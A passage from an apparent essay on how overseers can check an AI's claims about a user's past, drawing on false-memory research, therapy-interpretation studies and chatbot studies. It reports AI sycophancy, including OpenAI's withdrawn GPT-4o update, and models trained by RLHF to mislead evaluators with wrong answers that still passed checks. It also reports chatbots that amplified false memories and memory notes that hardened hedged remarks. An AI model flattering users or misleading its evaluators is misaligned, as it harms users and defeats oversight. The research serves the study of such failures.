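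### Bare assent and extended agreement

Conversation analysts, who study recorded talk turn by turn, have examined how people respond to such statements. Anita Pomerantz showed in 1984 that people in everyday conversation tend to agree promptly and to delay or soften disagreement. A quick "yes" to a therapist may therefore be little more than politeness.

Bercelli, Rossano and Viaro (2008) studied how clients respond when therapists reinterpret what they have said. They distinguish plain agreement from *extended agreement*, in which the client adds supporting material from their own experience. Freud made a similar distinction in preferring a yes that brings new memories. Extended agreement is more useful to an overseer because it may contain something to check. If the user replies, "Yes, and I stopped going to team lunches the month she arrived", a former colleague might remember whether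 that happened.

Even so, agreement backed by a personal example is weaker evidence that a statement is accurate than it appears. *Divination by Prompt* describes users connecting a chatbot's general statements to specific circumstances in their own lives. Forer's students could presumably have given an example of self-criticism if asked. Giving an example shows that the person understands the statement and can make it fit.

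The questioner also influences what the person adds. In *What to take up from the patient's talk?*, Savander, Voutilainen and colleagues (2024) studied 40 passages from ten psychiatric interviews in which patients volunteered a distressing experience. Clinicians responded by moving to a new medical or factual question, following up on part of the answer, giving an expert interpretation, giving advice, or restating the core of the experience from the patient's point of view. They cite an earlier study of interviews about the results of psychotherapy, in which the interviewers' repetitions and follow-up questions helped shape the meaning of patients' accounts. A chatbot that follows its interpretation with "What did that remind you of?" may have a similar influence.

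### Training a model on approval

Reinforcement learning from human feedback turns people's preferences into a reward. Developers can hire raters to look up the answer to a factual question, but raters judging a claim about a user's motives know only what the conversation shows about that user. The user knows more, and companies can collect users' reactions cheaply through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. However, a reward based on those reactions has the same weaknesses as personal validation.

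As with the childhood stories in the earlier example, training can amplify a small preference. If users approve of vague, pleasant interpretations somewhat more often than specific ones, the model can end up giving mostly vague ones, even if nobody wants it to be vague. Dickson and Kelly describe a similar risk for human clinicians, whose clients may praise them more for general statements than for accurate, specific ones.

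Training on approval can also make wrong answers more convincing. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer questions about long texts and solve programming problems. Human evaluators had between three and ten minutes to judge each answer, and the researchers checked their verdicts against the correct answers. After training, evaluators approved of more answers, but the models were no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the questions and 18 for the programs. Some of the faulty programs passed every test the evaluators wrote, although no one had told the models to mislead anyone. The models were small by current standards, and more time would probably have helped the evaluators. But the researchers could detect the problem only because they had the correct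 answers, since the approval ratings alone would have suggested that the models had improved.

OpenAI ran into a related problem with an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. It released the update on April 25, 2025, and began to withdraw it three days later because the model flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been holding flattery in check. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the standard evaluations looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like it. The company had no test specifically for *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with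 or flatter users excessively.

### Advice about personal conflicts

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured sycophancy in situations where there is rarely a correct answer. Across 11 leading models, AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when users described deception or illegal acts. The researchers then ran three preregistered experiments in which 2,405 participants received replies from either a sycophantic AI or a less agreeable one. The experiments used written scenarios and live chats about conflicts from participants' own lives. After a single interaction, those with the sycophantic AI were less willing to take responsibility and repair the conflict. They also rated its replies as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

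No one had established who was at fault in the participants' own conflicts, so any one person's refusal to apologize may have been reasonable. But participants were assigned to the two AIs at random, so on average the two groups should have been equally at fault. The difference between the groups must therefore have come from the AIs' replies.

The reason for the effect is less clear. An exploratory analysis in the 2025 preprint of the same work found that the sycophantic AI mentioned the other person and their point of view less often, which might have narrowed users' attention to their own side. However, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports a preregistered study of 1,099 people in which one conversation with a sycophantic AI did not increase blame of the other person or reduce perspective-taking, compared with a neutral AI. The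 two results are compatible, since someone can understand the other side and still feel no need to apologize.

The same paper also tested which kind of AI people prefer. Five hundred participants talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, unlabelled and in random order. The sycophantic one was the AI that 54.6% most wanted to continue with, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it were more likely to say it understood them best, while those who chose the challenging AI were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice. A developer who asked users only whether they felt understood would tend to reward the sycophantic model.

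### What agreement with the job example would show

Suppose the user answers "yes" to the claim that they left because they feared being compared with a colleague, as they once were with their brother. How much this answer should count depends on how readily the user would have accepted a false explanation. Suppose the claim starts with a 30% chance of being true, and the user would accept it 90% of the time if it were true and 70% of the time if it were false. A yes then raises the probability only to about 36%, while a no lowers it to about 13%, so with these numbers, contrary to Freud, the no is more informative. If the user accepted false explanations only 10% of the time, a yes would raise the probability to 79%.

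An overseer could estimate that acceptance rate by offering the user several made-up explanations that are as confidently worded as the AI's and at least as flattering. Some might be true by chance, so it would help to include a few that the user's employment records rule out. If the user accepts most of the made-up explanations, their agreement with the AI's explanation is weak evidence that it is true. Their agreement is stronger evidence if they reject all the made-up ones, though the user and the AI may just share the same idea of why people resign.

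The user's yes is also better evidence for some parts of the claim than for others. The user can report from memory whether someone compared the two brothers, although suggestion can produce false memories. But a bare yes to the idea that fear caused the resignation shows mainly that the user finds this explanation acceptable. The explanation isn't especially flattering, which counts slightly in its favor, but it may be more comfortable than admitting to poor work.

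The user's reasons for answering yes or no, which a thumbs-up button doesn't record, could be much more informative than the answer itself. "No, I had resigned before she was hired" would refute the claim if the dates confirmed it. "Yes, I kept asking my manager how her figures compared with mine" would give an overseer something to look for in old emails. Finding it would be evidence that the user had the fear, though not necessarily that the fear led to the resignation.

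## Recovered memories and claims about a person's past

Someone who agrees with a claim about their past may be sincere and still be repeating what they have just heard. The AI's sentence about the job includes the claim that someone once compared the user with their brother. If the user then pictures this happening at the dinner table, they may be remembering it, or they may be imagining it because the AI brought it up. Psychologists and therapists argued over this problem in the 1980s and 1990s, when many adults came to believe, often during therapy, that they had suffered sexual abuse as children and had long forgotten it.

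### The dispute

Many therapists held that people can lose all awareness of childhood abuse and recover the memory as adults, and that a therapist who doubts a true memory adds to the harm. Abuse seldom has witnesses, and children often keep it secret. *Is It Time to Leave the Shopping Mall Behind?* (Szojka, Block and La Rooy, 2025) cites an estimate that, in abuse cases investigators later substantiated, half of the children had at first denied the abuse. A memory can also return without having been repressed, because someone may not think about an event for decades, or may think about it and then forget having done so.

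Memory researchers such as Elizabeth Loftus replied that some therapists were creating the memories they believed they were uncovering. *Creating False Memories* (Loftus, 1997) quotes a popular author's advice that patients imagine being abused "without worrying about accuracy", and cites surveys in which 22% of clinical psychologists told clients to give free rein to the imagination. With a church counselor's help, a woman in Missouri came to remember her father repeatedly raping her and twice making her pregnant, but a medical examination showed that she had never been pregnant. People can accept painful stories about themselves, as well as the flattering kind that Forer's students liked.

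Both sides could be right, since some recovered memories may be true and others false. The practical problem was telling which kind a particular patient had. Loftus wrote that without corroboration, even the most experienced evaluator can do little to tell a true memory from a planted one. She added that experiments on false memory raise doubts about long-buried memories but do not disprove them.

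### Lost in the mall

Loftus and Pickrell (1995), in *The Formation of False Memories*, tested whether suggestion could produce a memory of an entire event. They asked relatives of 24 adults for three true stories from each person's childhood and for details of a typical family shopping trip. They used these details to make up a fourth story, in which the person got lost in a mall or large store at about age five, cried, and got back to the family with an elderly woman's help. The relative confirmed that no such event had happened. Participants thought all four stories came from the relative. They wrote down what they remembered and then discussed it in two interviews.

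Seven of the 24 participants at first remembered the false event fully or partly, and six (25%) still did in both interviews. They described it in fewer words than their true memories and rated it as less clear. At the end, the researchers revealed that one story was false, and 19 of the 24 correctly identified it. Loftus and Pickrell said they had shown only that such false memories can occur, and made no claim about how common they are.

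Murphy, Dawson and colleagues repeated the study with 123 people in Ireland (*Lost in the Mall Again*, 2023). Their coders judged that 15% had a false memory at the written stage and 35% by the second interview. The increase may have occurred because the interviewers encouraged people to imagine what they could not recall. Most of these memories were partial, with 8% of participants having a full one. When asked directly, 14% said they remembered the event, and another 52% did not remember it but believed it had happened.

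Andrews and Brewin, two longstanding critics of such studies, then went through the transcripts. *Lost in the Mall?* divided the story into six core details and found that people with a supposed false memory explicitly recalled fewer than two of them on average. A fifth of those with a "full" memory did not recall being lost. About half described a real experience that resembled the invented one. Their Scientific American article, *People Likely Aren’t as Susceptible to False Memories as Researchers Thought*, quotes a participant who did not remember the suggested event but said that getting lost in the shop was "a regular occurrence". Andrews and Brewin accepted only five of the 43 supposed false memories, which came from 4% of all participants.

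In a reply, *Still Lost in the Mall* (2025), Wade and colleagues objected that memory is reconstructive. They argued that a false memory may well combine suggested details with traces of real experience, so a count that excludes such mixtures will be too low.

Both sides accepted that the mall story was almost certainly false. They disagreed about whether people remembered it, which no one could check. Murphy's coders had an agreement score of 0.60, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Szojka and colleagues point out that agreement in the reanalysis was as low as 0.49. The false-memory rate from the interviews is 4%, 14% or 35%, depending on who judges them and how. In their own answers, 66% of participants reported remembering or believing the story. Much of that belief was reasonable, though, because people thought a parent had said it happened.

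It is also unclear how far these results apply to abuse. Getting lost is common and easy to imagine, and a trusted relative appeared to support the experimenters. In one study that Szojka and colleagues describe, children were far more likely to accept a false story about getting lost than one about an enema. Wade and colleagues answer that real cases can involve suggestive pressures absent from the laboratory. Abuse may also happen many times, as may comparison with a brother. One researcher in PsyPost's *Psychologists implant false beliefs to understand how human memory fails* says it is still an open question whether laboratory methods can reliably produce false memories of repeated events.

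### Looking for outside evidence

In *The Reality of Recovered Memories* (2007), Geraerts, Schooler and colleagues looked for outside evidence about memories of abuse that people already had, since planting such memories would be unethical. Through newspaper advertisements, they found 71 people who had always remembered being sexually abused as children and 57 who believed they had once been completely unaware of their abuse. Forty-one of the 57 had recalled the abuse outside therapy and the other 16 in therapy.

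Two raters, who did not know what type of memory each participant had, interviewed other people who might know about the abuse. They counted a memory as corroborated if someone had learned of the abuse within a week of it happening, if someone else reported abuse by the same person, or if the perpetrator admitted it. They corroborated 45% of the continuous memories, 37% of those recalled outside therapy and none of those recalled in therapy.

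The difference between the first two figures could easily be due to chance, so memories that return unprompted may be about as trustworthy as ones people never lost. Chance is a less likely explanation for the zero, even though that group had only 16 people. If the setting made no difference, all 15 corroborated recovered memories would come from the outside-therapy group only about three times in a thousand.

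People who recalled abuse outside therapy were also much more surprised by the memory than people who recalled it in therapy, and more surprising memories were more likely to be corroborated. Geraerts and colleagues took this as a sign that people in therapy had come to expect such a memory. They could not tell whether therapists had created the expectation or whether people who already suspected abuse were more likely to seek therapy.

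*Cognitive mechanisms underlying recovered memory experiences of childhood sexual abuse*, a companion study by Geraerts, Lindsay and colleagues, found that people who had recovered memories of abuse through suggestive therapy were more prone to false memories on memory tests. Those who had recovered them spontaneously tended to forget that they had remembered something before, so some of them may never have lost the memory of the abuse.

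Missing corroboration does not prove that a memory is false. The raters found no corroboration for 55% of the people who had always remembered their abuse. If a child told nobody, there is nobody to ask, and that child might also be more likely to need therapy later. Geraerts and colleagues found no sign that the therapy group had talked about the abuse less often than the others, but a comparison involving 16 people could miss a real difference.

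How much a failed search for corroboration should count against a memory depends on how likely the search was to succeed if the memory were true. Suppose a memory of abuse has an even chance of being true, and investigators can corroborate 45% of true memories and 5% of false ones. If they find nothing, the probability that the memory is true falls from 50% to about 37%. If the abuse was so well hidden that they could corroborate only 10% of true memories, the probability falls only to about 49%.

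Corroboration can also mislead. Geraerts and colleagues acknowledge that a second accuser might have developed a false memory after hearing about the first accusation.

### Narrative truth and historical truth

Patients may feel better after recovering a memory whether or not the event took place. In the 1982 book *Narrative Truth and Historical Truth*, the psychoanalyst Donald Spence distinguished historical truth, which is what happened, from narrative truth, which an account has if it makes coherent and convincing sense of a person's life. He argued that narrative truth may be what makes an interpretation helpful.

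Freud had compared the analyst to an archaeologist who digs up the past. Spence thought the comparison misleading, because the analyst has access to the past only through the patient's words, and the analyst's questions and expectations affect those words. After months of conversation, neither of them can easily separate what the patient remembered from what they constructed together. Freud had conceded in "Constructions in Analysis" that a firm belief in a construction can help a patient as much as a recovered memory.

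The main objection is that patients and courts act on historical truth. A patient who believes that a parent abused them may confront the parent, cut off contact or go to court. The parent's guilt does not depend on whether the belief brought relief. A therapist could tell the patient that the account is only a useful story, but it might then stop being useful, since much of its effect comes from the patient's belief that it happened.

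Brown and Reavey, in *False Memories and Real Epistemic Problems*, question whether anyone can draw a clear line between true and false memories. Courts, clinics and families each have their own procedures for deciding whether a memory is accurate, and Brown and Reavey hold that every memory is at most "as-yet-unfalsified" by one of these procedures. But if a therapist and a judge reach opposite conclusions about what a father did, at least one of them is wrong, even though they rightly ask for different amounts of evidence.

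### The Ramona cases

Holly Ramona was a 19-year-old student when she began therapy for bulimia and depression in 1989. According to the appeals court opinion in *Ramona v. Superior Court* (Ortega, 1997), her therapist, Marche Isabella, asked at the first session whether she had suffered sexual abuse, and told her that 60 to 80% of her patients with eating disorders had experienced abuse of some kind. Ramona reported none.

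A few months later she began to have flashbacks involving her father, Gary, and was unsure whether they were memories. Isabella told her that only people with special training could lie under the sedative sodium amytal. Ramona asked for an interview under the drug, and afterward still doubted what she had said. Isabella and Ramona's mother, along with a psychiatrist and a nurse, assured her that she had not lied. She then became convinced that her father had molested her, and confronted him. He lost his job, and her parents divorced.

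The drug interview was not an independent check, though it looked like one. In a 1973 California case, a defendant had demonstrably lied under sodium amytal, and experts testified that the drug makes people extremely suggestible. Nobody recorded Ramona's interview or her earlier descriptions of the flashbacks, so her account before the assurances could not later be compared with her account after them.

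Gary Ramona sued the therapists in *Ramona v. Isabella*. In May 1994 a jury decided that they had "negligently reinforced" false memories, and awarded him $500,000. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Verdict Heats Up Memory Debate* (1994), the foreman said that the jurors were still uncertain whether the abuse had happened. His daughter Holly told the newspaper that she had no doubt it had, and that the memories had explained her strange relationship with her father and helped her control her binge eating and depression. In Spence's terms, the account had narrative truth for her. The therapists had treated it as historical truth without any outside evidence, and the relief it brought her was not evidence that the abuse had happened.

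She also sued her father. In 1997 the appeals court excluded her testimony and ordered the case dismissed because there was no other substantial evidence. Ortega reasoned that the drug interview had tainted her memory and made effective cross-examination impossible. A lawyer can expose a liar or draw out a witness's doubts, but Ramona sincerely believed what she was saying and no longer had any doubts. The court also excluded flashbacks that began two years after the interview and that no one had discussed in it.

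The California Supreme Court had taken a similar approach in 1982, when Mosk's opinion for the court excluded testimony from witnesses who had undergone hypnosis to restore their memory of the events. Such rules protect people from false accusations, but they also keep a witness from testifying to a true memory that someone else has contaminated.

### False memories from chatbots

Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, tested whether a chatbot could have this effect. Their 200 participants watched a silent video of an armed robbery. One group went straight to a memory test. The others first answered 25 questions about the video, five of them misleading. One was about a security camera where the robbers "dropped off the car", although they had arrived on foot.

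Some participants answered these questions in a survey, and some answered a chatbot that followed a fixed script. The rest talked to a language-model chatbot that the researchers had instructed to agree with people's answers and reinforce them. When a participant answered as if the nonexistent car were real, this chatbot said the answer was correct, described the car further and praised the participant's attention to detail. The table gives the average share of the five false details that participants later remembered as real.

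| Before the memory test | Same day | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Agreeing chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The scripted and agreeing chatbots asked the same questions, so the difference of about 10 points on the first day came from the agreement and elaboration. At first, people who had talked to the agreeing chatbot made more than three times as many errors as people who had answered no questions. A week later they made less than twice as many, because the other group's errors had increased. They were still more confident in their false memories than the other group. The chatbot was instructed to agree, so the experiment does not show how often ordinary chatbots would do the same, though a tendency to agree with users is a known fault in them.

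In a second experiment, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (*Slip Through the Chat*, 2025) had 180 people read an article. Some then read a summary of it or discussed it with a chatbot, and either could be honest or subtly misleading. The misleading summary increased false memories, and the misleading chatbot increased them further. PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation* notes that the researchers tested memory immediately and used material with no personal importance to the participants. Childhood memories matter more to people, which might make them harder to change, but they are also much older, and Loftus notes that faded memories are easier to alter.

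A more careful tone might not solve the problem. Ost, Foster and colleagues told people about false childhood events, supposedly reported by their parents, and had a trained interviewer question them appropriately. Even so, by the third interview, one participant gave a full false report and six gave partial ones.

An AI system can also distort its own record of what a user said. Many chatbots and AI agents store notes from earlier conversations and consult them later. Kwon (2026) found in *Manufactured Confidence* that note-keeping software can turn a casual, hedged remark into a confident statement with a date attached, which the agent then treats as established. Kwon's tests mostly concerned decisions about granting access, but the same thing could happen to what users say about their past. If a user says "I suppose Dad might have compared us sometimes", the AI could later rely on a note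 that their father compared them with their brother.

In Kwon's tests, labeling such notes "unverified" did not help, but keeping their original tentative wording did. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) reports that ChatGPT determines what goes into its stored memory about users far more than the users do. An overseer who checks the AI's claim against that memory may therefore find only an earlier version of the same claim.

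### Why an overseer who reads the conversation is affected too

Suppose an overseer judges the claim about the brother by reading the whole conversation. At first the user does not recall any comparisons, but a few replies later they describe their father saying at dinner that the brother would have done better. If the user built this scene from the AI's suggestion, the AI's guess is the only source for the claim, even though the user's vivid memory seems to be a second one.

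Murphy and colleagues put 1,006 mock jurors in much the same position, asking them to read interview extracts without warning them that some of the events were false. Jurors believed that the participant had got lost in 70% of cases where the participant claimed to remember it, and still in 56% of cases where coders had found no memory at all. One likely reason is that the interviewers spoke of the event as a fact, with phrases such as "the time that you got lost". Murphy and colleagues reported only the jurors' judgments of the false event, so these figures do not show how well jurors could tell it from a true one. Szojka and colleagues also object that real jurors hear cross-examination and receive instructions about credibility, although this objection applies less to the overseer of a chatbot, who usually has neither.

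A user's memory of the comparisons is much stronger evidence if the user mentioned them before the AI did. Suppose there is an even chance that the comparisons happened. Suppose also that, when asked an open question about childhood, 60% of users would mention them if they happened and 5% would if they did not. If a user then mentions them, the probability that they happened rises to about 92%. If the AI suggests them first, perhaps 90% of users would report remembering them if they happened and 35% would if they did not, which is the rate that Murphy's coders found for the mall story. The same memory then raises the probability to only 72%.

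An overseer can see from the transcript who raised the subject, but not what the user would have said if the AI had asked an open question instead. Having a second AI model, or ten, read the same transcript doesn't remove this limitation.

The overseer needs evidence that the conversation could not have influenced, such as a letter or school report from the time. A family photograph might help if it is the original, but MIT Media Lab describes an experiment in which AI-generated videos of AI-edited images roughly doubled people's false recollections.

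Relatives can help too. In a filmed demonstration of the mall study, a participant named Becca could not believe her new memory was false, so she telephoned her divorced parents, who each independently told her the event had never happened. The user could also call their brother, but would need to ask an open question, such as what their father was like at dinner. If the user begins with "Do you remember how Dad used to compare us?", the question will contaminate the brother's answer as well.

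## Therapists' interpretations compared with case formulations and outcomes

Therapists can seldom question a patient's relatives or search old school reports to check an interpretation, so researchers studying whether accurate interpretations help patients had to score accuracy from therapy transcripts. They compared each interpretation with a *case formulation*, an account of the patient's central problem written by independent judges. Then they tested whether patients improved more when the interpretations they received matched the formulation more closely. This research uses agreement with the formulation and later improvement as stand-ins for truth.

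### The Core Conflictual Relationship Theme

The psychologist Lester Luborsky began developing the best-known formulation of this kind, the Core Conflictual Relationship Theme (CCRT), in the 1970s. It is based on the idea that people repeat a pattern in their relationships and reveal it in the stories they tell. Freud had described patients repeating old patterns with their analyst, which he called *transference*.

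*Understanding Transference* (Luborsky and Crits-Christoph, 1998) describes the procedure. One set of judges reads the transcripts of two early sessions, usually the third and fifth, and marks the relationship episodes, which are stories the patient tells about dealing with a particular person. They rate each story's completeness from 1 to 5. "I met Joe and we talked" gets a 1. To reach 2.5, the usual minimum, the story must include enough detail to show what the patient wanted, how Joe responded and how the patient reacted. The method normally uses ten episodes.

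Other judges code each episode for the patient's wish, the response of others, and the response of the self, meaning what the patient then felt or did. They may stay close to the patient's words or make a moderate inference. The wish and responses that occur in the most episodes form the CCRT. The judges then reread all the episodes with this preliminary theme in mind, because later episodes can clarify earlier ones. Rereading may also lead them to see the theme where it is barely present.

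To score an interpretation, another group of judges rates from 1 to 4 how closely it matches each component of the patient's theme. One patient's theme was a wish to be close, rejection by others, and feeling lonely, depressed and anxious. Her therapist told her that she was still attached to a man who had broken up with her, and that giving him up was harder because the decision had been his. The judges' average ratings were 3.67 for the wish, 4 for the rejection, and no more than 1.33 for any of the three feelings.

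### Scoring the sentence about the job

Suppose the user in the job example has told ten such stories about managers, friends and family. The table shows how judges might score the AI's sentence about the colleague and the brother.

| Component | Theme in the user's stories | Match in the AI's sentence | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wish | To be valued for their own work (7 of 10 stories) | Only implied | 2 |
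| Response of others | Compare the user with someone better (6 of 10) | Stated twice | 4 |
| Response of the self | Feels inadequate and withdraws (5 of 10) | Fear, and leaving the job | 3 |

The average for the wish and the response of others is 3, far above the 1.65 that real therapists averaged in the main study of this kind. If a dated letter showed that the user resigned before the colleague arrived, the sentence would be false, but its score would stay the same because the judges compare it only with the theme. "You left because your commute had doubled" would score 1 on every component even if it were true, because a commute is not a pattern in relationships.

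The high score makes the AI's explanation somewhat more plausible, because comparisons that come up in six of ten stories probably matter to the user. But the theme describes how the user tells stories about other people. It doesn't show that those people behaved as described, or that the pattern caused this resignation.

The listener may have shaped the stories, as can happen with recovered memories. Luborsky and his colleagues found some evidence against this in therapy, since patients' themes before treatment were much like those in the early sessions. An overseer of a chatbot could likewise collect users' stories before the AI offers any interpretation.

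Luborsky and Crits-Christoph acknowledge that they use "accuracy" only as shorthand for a match with the CCRT. They have no external criterion and question whether one is possible. The measure therefore compares a therapist's interpretation with the judges' interpretation of the same patient. In the main study, the judges who wrote the themes and rated the matches were experienced clinicians, so they may have shared the therapists' assumptions about what troubles people.

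The same problem would arise if a developer rewarded a chatbot for matching a theme that another AI model had extracted. The chatbot could earn a high reward by using the theme to explain everything, such as by citing fear of comparison as the reason for the resignation, the divorce and the move to another city.

### How well the judges agree

Across eight samples, the judges' average agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.60 for the wish, 0.68 for the response of others and 0.71 for the response of the self. Judges received partial credit when one judge's most common category was the other's second most common. Luborsky and Crits-Christoph consider these levels of agreement good. They left a study with agreement between 0.14 and 0.58 out of the averages, on the grounds that its procedure differed.

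In one sample of 19 patients, two judges agreed on the response of others every time, but their chance-corrected agreement was only 0.60, partly because the patients' themes varied so little. Shared themes raise the same difficulty as Forer's personality sketch, since an interpretation about wanting closeness and meeting rejection would match many people. Researchers could test for this by also scoring each interpretation against a different patient's theme. If those scores were nearly as high, the interpretations would be too general to reveal much about the individual.

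### Compatibility with the patient's plan

Another group of researchers compared interpretations with the patient's "plan". Their approach, control-mastery theory, holds that traumas leave people with harmful beliefs, and that patients come to therapy with an unconscious plan to disprove those beliefs. *The therapeutic effects of the therapists’ ability to pass their patients’ tests* (2022) lists the five parts of a plan: the patient's goals, the beliefs that stand in the way, the traumas behind them, the ways the patient may test the therapist, and the insights that would help. For example, a man whose parents neglected him may believe that he deserves rejection. If he suddenly threatens to quit therapy, he may be testing whether the therapist wants to be rid of him, and the therapist passes by encouraging him to stay.

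Judges read the first sessions and rate how relevant each proposed item is to the patient. Other judges rate how well the therapist's statements fit the resulting plan. In the 2022 study's five cases, reliability averaged 0.90 for the plans and was 0.72 for ratings of whether therapists had passed a test. These figures are not directly comparable with those for the CCRT, because they are based on a different statistic and the judges rated items already written for them.

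A plan could lead to a different verdict on the job example. Judges who accept this theory might conclude that the user believes success would humiliate their brother, and leaves each job before winning the comparison. The AI's sentence, which says the user feared the comparison, might then score poorly even though it closely matches the CCRT. Judges within each group could still agree well with one another.

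Tishby and Messer (1995), in *The relationship between plan compatibility of therapist interventions and patient progress*, studied two patients using a plan from a cognitive-dynamic theory and another from object relations theory, which emphasizes a person's inner images of important people. Judges agreed closely on how well therapists' statements fitted each plan, so high agreement cannot show which theory describes the patient correctly.

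### The 1988 study of accuracy and improvement

The main study of accuracy and improvement is by Crits-Christoph, Cooper and Luborsky (1988), and Luborsky and Crits-Christoph reprint it. Its 43 patients saw 28 therapists for about a year on average. Most had anxiety, long-lasting depression or a personality disorder. From two early sessions, the researchers kept only the statements that two judges had independently identified as interpretations, about six per patient. None of the judges knew how the therapy had turned out.

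The researchers combined accuracy on the wish and accuracy on the response of others into one score. This score correlated 0.44 with residual gain, a measure of improvement that allows for the patient's condition at the start, and 0.38 with rated benefits, a composite rating of improvement. Accuracy on the response of the self correlated only 0.07 and 0.16 with these outcomes, and neither correlation was statistically significant. The researchers suggest that patients may already be aware of their own reactions and gain less from hearing about them.

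A correlation of 0.44 means that differences in accuracy account statistically for about 19% of the differences in improvement. The estimate comes from 43 patients, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.16 to 0.65.

The result held after the researchers allowed for therapists' technical errors and for the *alliance*, the quality of the working relationship between patient and therapist. They also measured accuracy early, so improvement late in therapy could not have caused it. But no one randomly assigned patients to accurate or inaccurate interpretations. Patients who can describe their relationships clearly by the third session may be easier to interpret and more likely to recover. The researchers raise similar possibilities, including that healthier patients may receive more accurate interpretations.

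Psychodynamic theory holds that interpretations work by increasing self-understanding. Judges rated how well the same 43 patients understood their own CCRT, and the total score hardly predicted improvement, with correlations of 0.04 and 0.12. Patients' understanding of the theme in some relationships predicted improvement better, but self-understanding did not grow overall between the two sessions, and changes in it did not predict improvement. The time between sessions may have been too short for insight to develop. Across 22 studies of various therapies, insight correlated with improvement at 0.31 on average. But clinicians judged insight in most of those studies, so patients may have scored high by accepting an explanation that their clinician believed.

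### Smaller studies and replications

Silberschatz, Fretter and Curtis (1986) studied plan compatibility in three depressed patients, and Zilcha-Mano and colleagues summarize the results in their systematic review. Patients tended to show greater "experiencing", or emotional involvement in exploring their own feelings, after interpretations that better fit their plans. The correlation was 0.54 for the patient whose therapy had an excellent outcome, 0.28 for the one with a moderately good outcome and 0.25 for the one with a poor outcome. Because the study compared interpretations given to the same patient, stable differences between patients cannot explain these correlations. But three patients are too few to establish a link between the size of the correlation and the outcome of therapy.

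Fit with the plan can also depend on how the therapist speaks. A therapist may correctly identify a patient's fear of acting independently but say so in a controlling way. Raters who returned to the 1986 data could reliably separate content from manner, and patients differed in which was more closely linked to experiencing. Part of the apparent benefit of a correct explanation may therefore have come from the therapist's tact.

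A 1996 study by Norville, Sampson and Weiss found a high correlation between plan compatibility and outcome, both at the end of therapy and six months later, but it had only seven patients. The 2022 study of five therapies found that patients made more progress within sessions when the therapist passed their tests. That supports the theory's advice on how to respond to patients, but a response such as encouraging someone to stay in therapy makes no claim about their past that could be accurate or inaccurate.

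Other studies found weaker links between accuracy and outcome. For each of 29 patients, Stigler, de Roten and colleagues (2007), in *Process research in psychodynamic psychotherapy*, derived one CCRT from the patient's stories and another from the therapist's interpretations, and measured accuracy as the overlap between the two. Accuracy was not significantly related to symptoms, social adjustment or patients' satisfaction. However, the treatment lasted only four sessions, which left little time for improvement, and a sample of this size could miss a moderate correlation. Palmieri, Cimmino Picone and colleagues (2025), in *Strengths and Limits of Psychodynamic Intervention Rating Scale (PIRS)*, describe a study of 11 patients in which accuracy predicted better outcomes only when measured in sessions where patient and therapist repaired a breakdown in their relationship.

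### Studies of how much therapists interpret

Most research has measured how often therapists interpret, not whether their interpretations are accurate. The systematic review by Zilcha-Mano and colleagues covered 18 samples with 1,011 patients, and only the 1986 and 1988 studies measured accuracy. Of the 20 results on immediate effects within a session, ten were positive, six neutral and four negative. Nine of the positive results came from two studies with a total of 28 patients. For outcomes at the end of treatment, the review found some evidence of benefit, but also neutral results and signs of harm in particular situations.

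A meta-analysis by the same team was more favorable. Zilcha-Mano, Keefe and colleagues (2023), in *Is the Use of Interpretations Associated With Treatment Outcome?*, combined 16 effects from 897 patients and reported that more use of interpretations went with better outcomes. The average correlation was −0.23, probably negative because outcome scores counted remaining symptoms, so lower was better. The correlation accounts for about 5% of the differences in outcome. It is also not evidence that the interpretations were true, because a therapist who offered ten false interpretations would count as using more of them than one who offered two true ones.

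Results for transference interpretations, which concern the patient's relationship with the therapist, are mixed. Yilmaz, Turkarslan and colleagues (2024), in *Transference interpretation and psychotherapy outcome*, found that 13 of 21 studies reported significant improvement on at least one measure. This standard is lenient, because a study with five independent measures would have about a 23% chance of at least one significant result even if the treatment had no effect. In a randomized trial in Norway, 100 patients received a year of therapy with or without transference interpretations. The two groups improved about equally on average, although patients with a history of poorer relationships did better with the interpretations.

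Patients sometimes do worse when therapists make heavy use of interpretation. Schut, Castonguay and colleagues (2005), in *Therapist Interpretation, Patient–Therapist Interpersonal Process, and Outcome in Psychodynamic Psychotherapy*, examined one early session from each of 14 patients with avoidant personality disorder. Their therapists had been trained to base interpretations on the core conflictual relationship theme (CCRT). The larger the share of a therapist's statements that were interpretations, the less the patient improved and the more hostile the exchanges were before and during the interpretations. Kadur, Lüdemann and Andreas (2020), in *Effects of the therapist's statements on the patient's outcome*, include a study of six depressed patients that linked interpretation and other skills to worse outcomes, and a study of psychoanalysis that linked interpretation to better ones.

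The direction of cause is unclear here too, since therapists may interpret more when therapy is already going badly. Schut and colleagues describe an earlier, informal look at patients who dropped out, which suggests that interpreting more and therapy going badly can each lead to the other. A patient complained about the therapist's focus on painful feelings, and the therapist interpreted the complaint as transference. The patient disagreed or fell silent, the therapist interpreted that as well, and they began to argue. At the end of the session the patient agreed to come back but never did, so an overseer who relied on that agreement would have wrongly recorded a success.

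### From "it helped" to "it was true"

Suppose that future research proved that interpretations with high accuracy scores cause patients to improve. It would still take a further argument to show that those interpretations are true. Freud offered one in a 1917 lecture, where he said that patients overcome their conflicts only if what the analyst tells them tallies with what is real in them. Grünbaum, in the 1984 book *The Foundations of Psychoanalysis*, named this the *tally argument*. In his reconstruction it runs roughly as follows:

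1. Only psychoanalysis can give patients correct insight into the unconscious causes of their neurosis.
2. No patient makes a lasting recovery without that insight.
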